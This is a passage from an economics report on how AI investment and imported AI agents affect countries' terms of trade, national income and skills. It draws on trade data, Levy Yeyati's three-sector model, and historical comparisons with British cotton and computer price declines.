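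Taiwan is the main source of computing hardware, which makes up about half of the imports. Axios' *The AI boom's hidden cost* reports that Mexico is the largest source overall, at around a quarter, because it also sells electrical, cooling and networking equipment. In 2025 American imports from Mexico rose by more than 6% while imports from Canada fell, although both faced the same tariff treatment. Waugh attributes most of the difference to AI hardware.

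American goods imports reached a record $365bn in October 2026, and capital goods such as computers and chips accounted for 64% of that month's increase, according to *Trump's AI ambitions collide with trade policy goals* (Osmonbekov, 2026).

Waugh's figures are in dollars and don't separate price from volume.

### South Korea: half price, half volume

South Korea's statistics do allow price changes to be separated from volume changes. The Bank of Korea publishes the value and volume of goods trade, and dividing value by volume gives the change in price. The volume and value figures below compare October 2026 with a year earlier and come from Xinhua's *S. Korea's export volume surges at record pace in October* (2026).

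| | Value | Volume | Implied price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exports | +107.6% | +43.9% | +44.3% |
| Imports | +36.6% | +14.9% | +18.9% |
| Terms of trade | | | +21.3% |

About half of the growth in South Korea's exports came from higher prices and half from larger shipments. With better terms of trade and larger shipments, the country's exports can pay for 75% more imports than a year earlier.

Memory chips account for most of the growth in Korea's exports. Chip exports rose 259% from a year earlier to $56.4bn in October, according to The Korea Times' *Korea's monthly exports hit $115.3 bil. in Oct. on strong chip sales* (2026). That is 49% of all exports and 73% of the total increase. Other exports grew by about a third, though higher oil prices raised the value of some, such as petroleum products. Export volumes of transformers and data-centre batteries also grew (홍, 2026, *10월 수출물가 상승 전환⋯환율·유가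 하락에 수입물가 ↓*).

South Korea's terms of trade would have improved even more if the oil it imports had been less expensive. The Dubai price averaged $111 a barrel in October.

### Taiwan and Mexico: higher sales, less certain gains

Taiwan's exports rose 58.9% to a record $96.8bn in October, according to EconoTimes' *Taiwan's October Exports Set Record at US$96.76 Billion as Tech Shipments Surge* (2026). The value of its imports rose faster, by 75.1%.

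The split between price and volume is less clear in Taiwan than in South Korea. Producer prices there rose 19.7% over the same year, according to EconoTimes' *Taiwan Producer Prices Jump 19.66% as Central Bank Confirms Intervention* (2026), but they are only a rough guide to export prices because oil and chemicals drove part of the increase. If export prices rose by the same amount, export volume grew by about a third.

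Taiwan's terms of trade have probably improved much less than South Korea's. Its server makers buy memory, so the rise in memory prices that benefits South Korea raises their costs. They can pass the increase on to American customers, but Taiwan earns nothing extra from that.

American servers come largely from Mexico and Vietnam, and Mexico's exports of AI-related products now rival its exports of car parts, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026). Mexico also buys a growing amount of AI hardware from the United States, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Much more than microchips*. This suggests that Mexico assembles some American parts into finished machines and ships them back.

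Suppose a Mexican factory sells a server for 100 and pays 90 for imported parts. If the parts rise 20% in price and the factory passes on the cost, the server sells for 118. Mexico's export price has risen 18%, but the factory still has 10 left for wages and profits. *Mapping AI Economic Complexity* (Moon, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) warns that export statistics in general don't measure what a country earns from AI, because they include imported inputs and goods that the country merely re-exports.

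The gain for copper and energy exporters is less clear. Data centres use only a small share of the world's copper, so they can add to a price rise but rarely cause one. Little electricity crosses borders, so data centres' growing demand raises local power bills more than any country's export prices. Oil exporters' terms of trade improved greatly in 2026, but more because of conflict in the Middle East than because of AI.

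### What happens if the investment slows

Hardware orders depend on how fast AI companies are adding capacity, so orders can fall while AI use is still growing. Suppose the world's data centres have 100 servers. This year they add 50 and replace 20 old ones, so they buy 70. Next year they start with 150, add 30 and replace 30, so they buy 60. Capacity grows by 20% that year, but server sales fall by 14%.

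Memory chip prices can fall much further than orders. New factories take years to build, so prices rise sharply when demand jumps. They fall sharply when the new factories open just as demand weakens. South Korea's chip exports fell by about a quarter in 2019 and again in 2023. If chip prices halved at October's volumes, the country would lose $28bn a month in export revenue, about two thirds of its trade surplus.

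Taiwan depends even more on the boom, since two categories of technology goods make up 83% of its exports. Xinhua's *Inflation in Taiwan exceeds warning threshold for 6th straight month* (2026) reports worries about this reliance and about stagnant wages. Xinhua, the Chinese government's news agency, has reasons to emphasize Taiwan's problems, but Taiwan's own trade data clearly show the concentration.

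American trade policy is another risk. Waugh found that 69% of AI-related imports, by value, were on at least one list of tariff exemptions. By the end of 2025 the effective tariff on these products was 4.5%, compared with 12.1% for other goods. He estimates that the American goods deficit would have been nearly $200bn smaller in 2025 without the AI boom. That gives a government that dislikes trade deficits a reason to end the exemptions. If it did, exporters might have to cut prices to keep customers.

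South Korea could also lose its gains without a crash if memory prices return to normal. India's price cuts are smaller but less likely to reverse, because AI is not expected to lose its ability to write software.

### Export prices by type of country

The table gives the likely direction of export prices while AI investment stays high.

| Main exports | Example | Export prices | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
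| Memory chips | South Korea | Sharply up, but volatile | Strong: official data separate price (+44%) from volume (+44%) |
| Advanced chips and servers | Taiwan | Up, by an uncertain amount | Fair: export value +59%, but only producer prices as a guide to price |
| Server assembly and electrical equipment | Mexico | Up, with little gain after paying for parts | Weak: Waugh measures value only |
| Copper and oil | Chile, Saudi Arabia | Up, mostly for other reasons | Weak for any effect of AI |
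| IT services | India | Down about 3% to 4% a year | Fair: Nomura's estimate and clients' demands, but no official price index |
| Call centres and back offices | Philippines | Probably down after inflation | Weak: revenue per worker only |
| Freelance writing and translation | Bangladesh | Down | Fair: early studies found 20% to 50% less demand, but few measured prices |
| Software billed for American companies | Ireland | Unclear | Weak: parent companies choose the internal charges |

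## Can a country earn enough abroad to pay for the AI it uses at home?

Many businesses that buy AI sell nothing abroad. A Brazilian accounting firm, for example, might bill local clients 100 a month, pay its staff 60 and leave 40 for its owners. If it replaces half the staff with a foreign AI agent that costs 15 and does the same work, its output per hour doubles and its owners keep 55. But the 15 goes abroad, so the owners and remaining staff share 85 instead of 100.

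Whether Brazil gains depends on what the dismissed staff do next. They used to earn 30 between them. If they find other work at the same pay, the country is 15 better off. If their new jobs pay half as much, it breaks even, and if they find no work, it is 15 worse off.

The AI supplier also wants to be paid in dollars, while the firm's clients pay in reais. Unless Brazil borrows, other Brazilian businesses have to export 15 more or Brazilians have to import 15 less. The model behind Levy Yeyati's price rule shows how much more a country would have to export, and when using AI helps it export more.

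### A model in which exports pay for AI

The model has three sectors. The tradable sector sells at a world price the country can't influence. Local services, such as accounting, sell only at home and can use AI agents. The third sector, which includes care and personal services, needs people for all its work. In Levy Yeyati's Brazilian data, households spend about 36% of their budgets on tradables, 35% on local services and 28% on the third sector.

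Part of each sector's revenue pays for tasks done by people or agents, and the rest goes to the domestic owners of land, buildings and equipment. Technology determines which tasks agents can do, and firms give agents those tasks whenever agents cost less than people.

Displaced workers look for other jobs, which pushes wages down until people would rather live on benefits or do unpaid work at home. Once wages reach that floor, further displacement reduces paid hours instead.

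Trade has to balance. After exporters have paid for their own agents, the tradable output that remains has to cover both the tradables that households buy and the AI bill of local services. That gives national income $E$ as

$$E=\frac{(1-\mu_T)\,Y_T}{\gamma_T+\gamma_N\,\mu_N}$$

where $Y_T$ is tradable output, $\mu_T$ and $\mu_N$ are the shares of revenue that tradable firms and local services pay to foreign AI suppliers, and $\gamma_T$ and $\gamma_N$ are the shares of household spending that go to the two sectors.

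When exporters use agents, $\mu_T$ rises and a larger share of their revenue goes abroad. But agents also lower their costs, so they produce more at the same world price. This raises $Y_T$, and the extra foreign currency they earn covers part of their AI bill.

When local services use agents, $\mu_N$ rises and tradable output stays the same. Accounting, for example, becomes cheaper and clients may buy more of it, but this brings in no dollars. At the wage floor, wider use of agents in local services therefore lowers national income if nothing else changes. Cheaper agents don't reduce the bill either, because firms are assumed to buy proportionally more when the price falls.

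### How cheap the agents have to be

A country's income can fall while it produces more, so Levy Yeyati also calculates value added at constant prices. When wages are at the floor, dismissed accountants produce nothing elsewhere, so replacing them frees no labour for other work. The country then gains only if the extra output made possible by cheaper work exceeds the payment to the foreign supplier.

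In Brazil, using more agents in local services raises value added only if the agents cost less than about 15% of what the domestic labour they replace costs. In tradables the threshold is about 66%, because exporters can expand into a world market.

Under the price rule, the price can't fall below the supplier's share of the domestic cost, so these limits also apply to the share. When the supplier's share is above the following values, further adoption lowers value added, however little AI costs to supply.

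| | Local services | Tradables |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 0.15 | 0.66 |
| Mexico | 0.17 | 0.45 |

Mexico's limit for tradables is lower because about 80% of that sector's value added goes to owners of capital, so cheaper work cuts exporters' costs only slightly. In the model, a 10% fall in the cost of doing tasks raises tradable output by about 16% in Brazil and 3% in Mexico.

In the earlier software repair example, the AI costs 13% of the labour it replaces when the local wage is $60 an hour, which is just below Brazil's limit for local services. When the wage is $10 an hour, it costs 80%, which is too much even for exporters. Poorer countries have the most to lose from a uniform world price because their wages are lower.

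### Brazil with a quarter of tasks done by agents

To keep national income unchanged, tradable output has to grow by the factor

$$\frac{1+\dfrac{\gamma_N}{\gamma_T}\,\beta_N\,m_N}{1-\beta_T\,m_T}$$

where $m_N$ and $m_T$ are the shares of tasks that agents do in local services and in tradables, and $\beta_N$ and $\beta_T$ are the shares of revenue that each sector spends on tasks. These are 0.494 and 0.583 in Brazil.

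If agents do a quarter of the tasks in local services and none in tradables, the factor is 1 + (0.354/0.364) × 0.494 × 0.25, or 1.12. If they do a quarter of the tasks in tradables only, it is 1/(1 − 0.583 × 0.25), or 1.17. If they do both, it is 1.31, which over ten years would mean 2.7% a year of extra growth in tradable output.

Whether output grows that much depends on the price of agents. The next table uses the model's equations and assumes that agents cost half as much as domestic labour and that firms can hire as many workers as they want at the floor wage.

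| Where agents do a quarter of tasks | Tradable growth needed | Tradable growth achieved | National income | Real consumption | Paid hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local services only | 12% | 0% | −11% | −5% | −14% |
| Tradables only | 17% | 27% | +9% | +6% | +4% |
| Both | 31% | 27% | −3% | +1% | −11% |

When only local services use AI agents, those services produce about 3% more with a third fewer paid hours, so their output per hour rises by more than half. National income still falls 11%, so the sector's productivity is a misleading measure of whether AI benefits the country.

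The AI bill in that case is only about 4% of the original income. To pay it, the country has to export about 11% of the tradables that households used to buy. Households spend a fixed share of their income on tradables, so their income has to fall about 11% too. Income falls this far because dismissed workers spend less on haircuts, meals and other local services, so the people who provide them also earn less.

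When both sectors adopt agents, the effect on national income depends on the price of agents. Brazil's national income does not fall if agents cost no more than about 46% of what domestic labour costs. Mexico needs tradable output to grow only 16%, but its exporters respond so weakly that agents would have to cost less than about 10% of what domestic labour costs.

A bill of 4% of income is more than thirty times the estimated share that the EU spends on foreign AI today. The model describes what could happen after much more adoption.

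### Why people can consume more while earning less

When both sectors use agents, national income falls 3% but consumption rises 1%. Consumption can rise because local prices fall, while the model measures income in terms of tradables, whose price doesn't change. Agents make accounting cheaper to produce, and weaker demand lowers the prices of other local services.

How much consumers benefit depends on what the supplier charges for agents. If only local services use agents, consumption rises only when agents cost less than about 16% as much as domestic labour. When they cost 5% as much, consumption rises about 5%, even though national income falls 11% and paid hours fall 14%.

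Average consumption can rise even while some people suffer large losses. People who keep their jobs enjoy lower prices, while those who lose them depend on benefits. The government then has to support more people out of a smaller national income.

A country has more trouble paying for AI at home when its exporters lose customers to AI and export prices fall. At the wage floor, a 1% fall in the price of tradables lowers Brazil's national income by about 2.4%, because exporters also cut production and lay off workers. In Mexico the loss is about 1.3%.

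### How much depends on the wage floor

The results reverse at full employment. If the dismissed accountants find other paid work, using cheaper agents raises value added at constant prices, even in local services. The accounting firm's country gains 15 instead of losing 15.

Brazil is closer to full employment than to mass unemployment. Its unemployment rate was 5.1% in the three months to October 2026, equal to the lowest on record, according to Agência Brasil's *Taxa de desemprego fica em 5,1% no trimestre encerrado em outubro* (2026). Levy Yeyati cautions that such figures can't show whether wages have reached the floor, because they leave out people who have stopped looking for work and because unemployment has other causes. Still, with a rate that low, it is hard to argue that most displaced workers couldn't find other work today.

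Workers' pay can fall even at full employment. In the model, agents reduce the share of national income that goes to wages, so wages fall unless national income grows enough to make up for it. Displaced workers move into care and other work that agents can't do, which lowers wages there too. If wages start well above the floor, more workers can be displaced before anyone stops working. When Levy Yeyati sets the floor a quarter or a half below the starting wage, fewer combinations of prices and supplier shares reduce consumption, and in some cases none do.

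He also fixes the wage floor in terms of tradables. When local prices fall, that wage buys more, so people might accept a lower one. If they did, more of them would keep working and the losses would be smaller.

### How good the numbers are

The Brazilian and Mexican figures come from national accounts for 2014, before generative AI existed. They describe what households bought and how industries divided their revenue between workers and owners, both of which change slowly. Using 2010 data, or sorting industries differently, puts the limit on the supplier's share in local services between 0.14 and 0.28. Agents in local services would have to be cheap in all of these cases.

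The figures for tradables are less reliable. Levy Yeyati treats all income that doesn't go to workers as coming from something fixed, such as land, which limits how far a sector can expand. But Mexican factories can buy more machines. When he replaces Mexico's figure with estimates of how readily American factories expand, consumption rises in many more cases. Those estimates would raise Mexico's limit for tradables from 0.45 to between about 0.68 and 0.79.

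Levy Yeyati assumes the share of tasks that agents do, the supplier's costs and the supplier's share, and he calls his charts maps of where gains and losses occur. Measuring those gains and losses for a real country would take records of completed tasks, including what the firm paid for the agent, how long people spent checking its work and what the same work would have cost with local staff.

The model also includes no new occupations, only more jobs in existing ones. Earlier technologies created many new occupations, and if AI does the same, fewer workers will end up at the floor.

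### Imported AI, informal work and foreign debt

Workers who lose their jobs in a poor country are more likely to turn to informal work, such as selling food on the street, than to stop working. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (Montes-Rojas, Toledo and Rodriguez Repeti, 2026) models a typical Latin American economy in which half the workforce has informal jobs, without contracts or social protection. Formal firms produce tradables with machines, workers and imported AI, while informal businesses use only labour and sell locally. Workers move freely between the two sectors, so informal work absorbs people who lose formal jobs.

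The economists simulate the effects of a 1% fall in the world price of AI over five years. If AI replaces formal workers fairly easily, formal employment falls very slightly and informal employment rises. If AI complements workers, both kinds of employment grow, and wages rise almost four times as much as in the first case. There are no direct estimates of how easily AI replaces workers in Latin America, so the economists test a range of values. Formal employment shrinks only when AI replaces workers considerably more easily than the usual dividing line in such models, because cheaper AI also leads firms to invest and produce more.

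Foreign debt falls in both cases. Montes-Rojas and colleagues attribute this partly to a smaller AI bill. That can't be right where AI replaces workers easily, because firms there increase their use of AI by a larger percentage than the price falls, so their AI bill rises. In that case, the improvement has to come from the extra tradable output.

This matches Levy Yeyati's result for exporters, for the same reason. The two models differ mainly in who uses AI. The Latin American model does not include firms like the accounting firm, which is formal but sells only at home, so it leaves out AI adoption that earns no foreign currency.

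The debt result also has a technical weakness. The household's budget equation counts foreign bonds as an asset, but the equation for foreign debt, which should be derived from it, counts the same quantity as a debt.

The outcome is worse when firms adopt AI for reasons other than price, such as managers' desire to seem modern. Firms then import more AI at no lower price, and in the simulation, output and wages fall for a time while foreign debt rises. Montes-Rojas and colleagues warn that even a fall in the price of AI could increase foreign borrowing in countries whose exporters respond weakly. They add that Brazil and Argentina have little room to borrow more.

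Levy Yeyati's model does not allow for borrowing, but it can show how much money a country would need from abroad. If agents did a quarter of the tasks in Brazil's local services and none in tradables, Brazil would have to receive about 4.4% of its original national income from abroad to restore that income. That is more than its AI bill before the money arrives, because people with higher incomes buy more local services and therefore more AI. A country could borrow that much for a few years, but not indefinitely.

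### When the contract comes up for renewal

The accounting firm can threaten to hire people again. This outside option, its best alternative if a deal fails, limits what the supplier can charge. After several years of agents doing the books, there may be fewer experienced bookkeepers to hire, and they may work more slowly.

Levy Yeyati adds a second period to his model to show how adopting AI affects a country's skills over time. Skills fade unless paid work renews them, so when people do less of a kind of work, the country has less skill in it later. Each firm is too small to affect the national supply of, say, bookkeepers, so none takes this loss into account when it adopts AI.

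Suppose that bookkeepers become a fifth less productive, so the cost of doing a task with domestic labour rises from 100 to 125, while the AI supplier's own cost stays at 10. If the supplier's price is its own cost plus a 0.1 share of the gap between the two costs, the price rises from 19 to 21.5. With a share of 0.8, it rises from 82 to 102, which is more than the 100 the firm used to pay its own staff but less than the 125 it would have to pay them now.

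This worsening in the terms of trade might not show up in the country's AI import bill. In the model, firms respond to the higher price by buying proportionally less AI, so they pay the same total for about a fifth less work.

A supplier can't raise its price where a rival's offer already caps it. Early discounts also help offset later increases. If suppliers compete for new customers by offering discounts as large as the gains they expect later, the customer loses nothing overall.

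Discounts can also create the dependence. *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (Lambiotte, 2026) models people who either work with their own skill or use AI, and who tend to copy more successful colleagues. Skills improve with practice and fade with reliance on AI. An expert's unaided work is worth 1, and work done with AI has a fixed value, which is higher when AI is cheaper.

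Experts start using AI only when work done with it is worth more than 1. Once everyone uses it and has lost their skills, they return to unaided work only if that value drops below 0.32 in the paper's standard case, or below 0.49 if people relearn skills twice as fast. Someone who goes back starts with almost no skill, so they do badly at first and set a poor example for others. A short period of low prices can therefore leave a whole population relying on AI after prices have gone back up.

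Lambiotte's model leaves out rival suppliers and assumes that people don't plan ahead. An accounting firm that expected a price rise could have a few bookkeepers keep up their skills.

Direct evidence that people lose skills after using AI is thin, and most of it comes from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found only one study. It followed 19 experienced doctors in Poland who look for growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. In the three months before their clinics introduced AI that points out such growths, the doctors found at least one in 28.4% of examinations. In the three months afterwards, the rate was 22.4% in the examinations they did without AI. The mix of patients or the season may explain some of the drop.

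Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, found no such loss among 13 doctors in Norway. The experienced doctors found growths of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before they used AI and in 27.2% after they stopped, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The less experienced doctors found more growths while using AI. After they stopped, they did about as well as before they started, once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients.

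Studies of learning new skills with AI have also had mixed results. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes an experiment in which software engineers who learned a new tool with AI scored 17% lower on a later quiz. In another experiment, people with an AI assistant did better on a test they took without it, and most of the gain lasted at least a week. The gains went mainly to people who had asked the assistant to explain things, while those who had it write text for them lost their gains.

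These people were all still practising or studying, with help from AI. A bookkeeper replaced by an agent gets no practice, and a firm with no junior bookkeepers isn't training anyone to become a senior one. This makes Levy Yeyati's assumption more plausible for agents than the Norwegian results suggest, but how fast an occupation would lose its skills is still a guess.

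## What happened to countries that imported earlier technologies?

India made about a quarter of the world's manufactured goods in 1750 and about 2% in 1900. It had exported hand-woven cotton cloth across the world, but by 1900 it was buying much of its cloth from British factories.

These shares come from Paul Bairoch's *International Industrialization Levels from 1750 to 1980* (1982). World manufacturing grew about fourfold over the period, so India's share would have fallen to about 6% even if its output had stayed the same. Its share fell to 2%, which implies that output fell by about two thirds, although any figure for 1750 is a rough estimate.

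### Cheap cloth made commodity exporters richer for a time

Machines made cotton goods much cheaper. Edward Baines recorded in his *History of the Cotton Manufacture in Great Britain* (1835) that a pound of fine yarn sold for 38 shillings in 1786 and just under 3 shillings in 1832, a fall of about 5% a year.

Countries that sold sugar, coffee or raw cotton gained because the cloth they imported became cheaper and Europe's growing factory towns paid more for their crops. Şevket Pamuk and Jeffrey Williamson found in *Ottoman De-industrialization, 1800–1913* (2011) that the Ottoman Empire's terms of trade more than doubled between the 1810s and the 1850s. Britain's terms of trade worsened for decades because it sold ever cheaper cloth and bought food and raw materials.

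The price changes that made the Ottoman Empire's exports more valuable also shrank its textile industry. Suppose a country's weavers produce cloth worth 5% of national income, and imported cloth then arrives at half the price. The country saves 2.5% of its income on cloth but loses whatever earnings the weavers can't replace. It breaks even if their new work pays half as much as weaving did, and gains if it pays more. Many Ottoman weavers could move into farming, where prices were rising.

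The longer-run effects were worse. Williamson argues in *Trade and Poverty* (2011) that the boom drew land and labour into a few crops and away from industry, where productivity might have kept growing. It also left these countries dependent on commodities whose prices fluctuated sharply. *Terms-of-Trade Shocks and Economic Performance, 1870–1940* (2003), which he wrote with Yael Hadass, estimates that better terms of trade raised long-run growth in rich industrial countries but not in poor commodity exporters. That estimate covers the years after the largest improvements in the terms of trade, so it may not apply to the early nineteenth century.

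Mexico kept more of its textile industry than most poor countries did. In *Mexican Exceptionalism* (2008), Rafael Dobado González, Aurora Gómez Galvarriato and Williamson give three reasons. Mexico had a smaller commodity boom to pull workers away from textiles, its wages stayed competitive, and after independence its government could protect and finance domestic mills.

### The dispute over India

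Unlike the Ottoman Empire, India had cloth as one of its main exports. This put it in the position Samuelson described, where a trading partner gets better at making what a country sells. *Deindustrialization in 18th and 19th century India* (Clingingsmith and Williamson, 2008) dates India's deindustrialization to roughly 1750–1860. By the end of that period, India had lost all of its export market for textiles and much of its home market.

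"Deindustrialization in 18th and 19th Century India" attributes the decline of India's textile industry to different causes before and after about 1810. In the earlier period, the Mughal Empire was breaking up and droughts were becoming more frequent, so harvests suffered and grain became more expensive. Weavers then needed higher money wages to buy food, which made Indian cloth less competitive abroad. British factories were still too small to cause most of the decline. After 1810, the falling price of British cloth became the main cause.

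Broadberry, Custodis and Gupta, in *India and the great divergence*, place the start of India's relative decline even earlier. They estimate that Indian income per head was over 60% of the British level in 1600 and under 15% by 1871. Indian income per head fell during the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, then stabilised in the nineteenth, when most of the British cloth arrived. They also estimate that industrial output fell slightly in the first three decades of the nineteenth century.

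India as a whole doesn't seem to have become much poorer while importing cheap cloth. But it failed to grow while Britain did, and the loss of its textile industry is one possible reason.

Trade policy is a third explanation. Britain put heavy duties on Indian cloth in the eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries, while British cloth entered India almost freely. In 1882 the colonial government abolished India's remaining duties on cotton goods, as Lancashire's manufacturers had wanted. *Globalization and the Great Divergence* (Williamson, 2008) asks whether India's deindustrialization differed from that of other poor countries, and the comparison with Mexico suggests that control over trade policy made some difference.

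Within India, cloth buyers gained, but hand spinners lost almost everything because machines replaced them completely. Hand weavers lasted much longer, since many switched to cheaper imported yarn to compete. Their position was a little like that of today's freelancers who use AI to keep up with clients who also have it.

### Who gained from cheap computers

In their working paper *It's Not What You Make, It's How You Use IT* (2002), International Monetary Fund economists Tamim Bayoumi and Markus Haacker studied a more recent fall in prices and asked whether countries that made information technology (IT) had gained more from it than countries that used it.

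Bayoumi and Haacker explained in an interview in the IMF's newsletter (*Middle East's best hope lies in urgently tackling economic and social reforms*, 2002) that they calculated the gains from cheaper computing in two ways. The first estimates how much more investment and consumption a country got because its money bought more computing. The second measures the saving directly, so if a computer cost $100 last year and costs $50 now, the buyer has gained $50. Because national statistics on IT differ greatly between countries, they used private databases on production and sales, together with American price indexes adjusted for exchange rates.

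An example with invented numbers shows why the answer differs from the one based on GDP. In this example, IT prices fall 11% in a year because productivity in making IT has risen by the same proportion.

| | Exporter of IT | Importer of IT |
|---|---|---|
| IT produced (% of GDP) | 10 | 1 |
| IT bought (% of GDP) | 3 | 4 |
| Added to real GDP | 1.10 | 0.11 |
| Effect of the terms of trade | −0.77 | +0.33 |
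| Added to real income | 0.33 | 0.44 |

The exporter's real GDP grows ten times as much from IT as the importer's, but its real income grows less. Each country gains 11% of what it spends on IT, wherever the equipment was made.

Bayoumi and Haacker found that Australia and New Zealand, which made almost no IT, were among the main beneficiaries of IT, while some of the largest producers were not. Haacker compared this with British cotton. Britain exported about half of its cotton goods, so falling prices passed half of the gain to foreigners. East Asian producers still benefited from IT, because they used more of it than other countries at similar income levels.

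Mann (2011), in *Information Technology, Globalization, and Growth*, repeated the exercise for 36 countries between 2000 and 2007, when IT prices fell about 8.5% a year, compared with 11% in the 1990s. Among countries that bought more IT than they made, each extra percentage point of GDP in net imports went with a gain 1.5 points larger, compared with 0.9 in Bayoumi and Haacker's data for the 1990s. Part of this relationship comes from how the variables are defined, since both the gain and net imports rise with a country's spending on IT.

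Among net exporters of IT, selling more of it made almost no difference to the gain. Most still gained, because large-scale production lowered their costs and many also bought components at falling prices. China imported components and exported computers, so its gains from cheaper imports offset its losses from cheaper exports. Indonesia exported a narrow range of products and lost overall.

Bayoumi was less accurate about profits in the interview, saying that competition kept IT from making money for its producers and that fallen technology shares would never fully recover. The claim about competition was largely true of memory chips and assembled computers, which many firms could make, but it was already false of software. Microsoft kept about half of its revenue as operating profit in the late 1990s. Technology shares did recover, and the Nasdaq index passed its 2000 peak in 2015. An importer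 of computers paid falling prices for the machines and a much steadier price for the operating system. For AI, the terms of trade depend on whether competition pushes prices down, as it did for memory chips, or suppliers keep high profit margins, as Microsoft did.

### South Korea and Taiwan before the AI boom

Memory chips have sharply improved South Korea's terms of trade in 2026, after worsening them for most of the previous three decades. A standard 16-megabit memory chip sold for around $50 in late 1995 and less than $10 a year later. In 1996, the year before the Asian financial crisis, South Korea's chip exports fell sharply and its current-account deficit widened to about $23bn.

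On the World Bank's index, South Korea's terms of trade fell by more than a third between 2000 and 2012. Taiwan's fell by a similar amount. Chips and other electronics explain only part of the decline, because both economies import nearly all their oil, and its price more than quadrupled between 2002 and 2012.

Neither South Korea nor Taiwan became poorer. South Korea's real GDP roughly doubled between 1995 and 2012, and its chip companies' sales kept growing as their costs fell along with their prices. But real income grew more slowly than output. In Taiwan, average wages adjusted for consumer prices barely rose in the 2000s while the economy kept growing. Falling export prices are one reason, because companies could sell far more and still have little extra money to pay their staff.

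These countries exported advanced manufactures, but the relative prices of their exports still fell, as Prebisch and Singer had expected for raw materials. Competition among sellers affected these prices more than how advanced the products were.

### The same computers, different results

Rich countries could all buy computers at similar prices, but some gained much more from them than others. Bayoumi was surprised by how far continental Europe, and especially Greece, Italy and Spain, lagged behind the United States, Australia and Sweden.

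Figures for output per hour in *The Productivity Gap between Europe and the United States* (Bart van Ark, Mary O'Mahony and Marcel Timmer, 2008) suggest that the difference was large.

| Growth in output per hour, per year | 1973–1995 | 1995–2006 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.2% | 2.3% |
| Fifteen EU countries | 2.4% | 1.5% |

Europe had been catching up with the United States in productivity for decades, but after 1995 it fell behind. By 2006, the difference in growth rates had added up to about 9% of output per hour. Van Ark and his colleagues trace most of this gap to services such as retail and wholesale trade, finance and business services, where American firms gained much more from new technology.

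In *Americans Do IT Better* (2012), Nicholas Bloom, Raffaella Sadun and John Van Reenen separated the effect of the firm from that of the country by studying American-owned businesses in Europe, which faced the same regulations, workers and computer prices as their neighbours. These businesses got more productivity from their IT than other multinationals did. When an American company took over a European establishment, its IT became more productive, but takeovers by companies from elsewhere had no such effect. They attributed the advantage mainly to how American managers hired, promoted, rewarded and dismissed people.

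National rules also seem to have mattered. Studies that Mann reviews link flexible labour markets and strong competition to larger gains from IT. A firm gains little from computers if it can't change its products or what its workers do. Falling import prices gave European countries a chance to benefit from IT, but the size of the gain depended on how their firms used it.

### Technologies arrive sooner but poor countries use them less

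In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn followed 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. They found that countries adopted a technology an average of 45 years after its invention, though newer technologies spread faster. Differences in adoption accounted for at least a quarter of the differences in income per head between countries.

*If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) extended the work to 25 technologies and 139 countries, and separated when a technology arrives from how much people use it. The method relies on adoption curves having about the same shape in every country, as they do for the number of telephone lines relative to GDP, plotted over time on a logarithmic scale. A curve further to the right means that telephones arrived later, and a lower curve means that the country uses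 fewer telephones for its income, however long it has had them.

The average delay in adopting a technology was 42 years. A long delay lowers productivity because the country works with older versions of the technology. If each year's version is 1% better than the last, a country 42 years behind has equipment about a third less productive than the newest.

Once a technology had arrived, countries outside the West used it 47% as intensively as Western countries, after adjusting for income. Because these countries were also poorer, the gap per person was much wider. For example, a country with a seventh of Western income and 47% of the intensity would have about one fifteenth as many telephones per head.

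Over two centuries, the delays before new technologies arrived shortened, most of all in poor countries. But poor countries fell further behind in how intensively they used those technologies. Comin and Mestieri find that late arrival explains much of the widening income gap between rich and poor countries in the nineteenth century, and that less intensive use explains the widening in the twentieth.

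Over the past two centuries, non-Western countries have narrowed the delay with which they adopt new technologies, but they have fallen further behind Western countries in how intensively they use them. In Comin and Mestieri's growth model, these two trends widen the income gap between Western and other countries 2.9-fold between 1820 and 2000. The actual ratio of incomes rose from 1.9 to 7.2, which they count as a 3.9-fold increase, so the model reproduces about 75% of it. An earlier version of their study, covering 15 technologies, attributed about 40% of the variation in income per head across countries to differences in intensity of use.

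Gregory Clark's *Why Isn't the Whole World Developed? Lessons from the Cotton Mills* (1987) gives an example of how the use of technology diverged between countries. Around 1910, mills in many countries ran similar machinery, but one New England textile worker did as much work as nearly six workers in India, China, Japan or Greece. India had imported the machines by then but still got much less out of each worker.

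The supplier's price can also limit use. In the growth model, a tax on the goods that embody a technology makes firms use less of it, and the government returns the revenue to households. A foreign supplier's markup would discourage firms in the same way, but it would hurt the country more than the tax because the money would go abroad.

AI has reached most countries quickly, but firms in some countries already use it far more than firms in others. If the pattern Comin and Mestieri found continues, poorer countries could end up further behind than Filippucci and colleagues project.

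### Falling prices favour the importer again

The closest parallel between AI and computers is the fall in price. Filippucci and colleagues judge the fall in AI's cost comparable to that of earlier digital technologies, but the estimate they cite, 80% in two years, is much faster than the average for IT hardware. IT hardware prices fell 11% a year in the 1990s, and at that rate an 80% fall would have taken about 14 years. Cotton yarn took nearly 30 years to become 80% cheaper.

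Whether this continues will depend on competition, and AI may be less competitive than cotton or memory chips. In *AI and International Trade*, Goldfarb and Trefler (2017) describe several advantages of size. A company must pay for a team of specialists however little it sells, and the same team can serve many products. Data can add a feedback loop in which more customers provide more data, which improves the product and attracts more customers.

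The strength of this loop is still disputed. The error in a statistical prediction falls with the square root of the amount of data, so a company needs four times as much data to halve the error. Google has argued that a rival with billions of searches has plenty of data. Microsoft has replied that many searches are so rare that only the largest company sees enough of them.

Goldfarb and Trefler wrote five years before ChatGPT's release. Since then, several companies have reached the frontier and others have published models only months behind it, so these advantages haven't produced a single dominant supplier. They may still limit the market to a handful of suppliers, far fewer than the Lancashire mills that competed to sell cloth to India.

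### A loom is bought once

Countries that imported British cloth could eventually import the machines that made it. Britain banned the export of most textile machinery until 1843, and then its engineering firms sold looms and spindles to anyone who could pay. Indian investors opened cotton mills in Bombay in the 1850s, and Japanese investors later opened mills in Japan.

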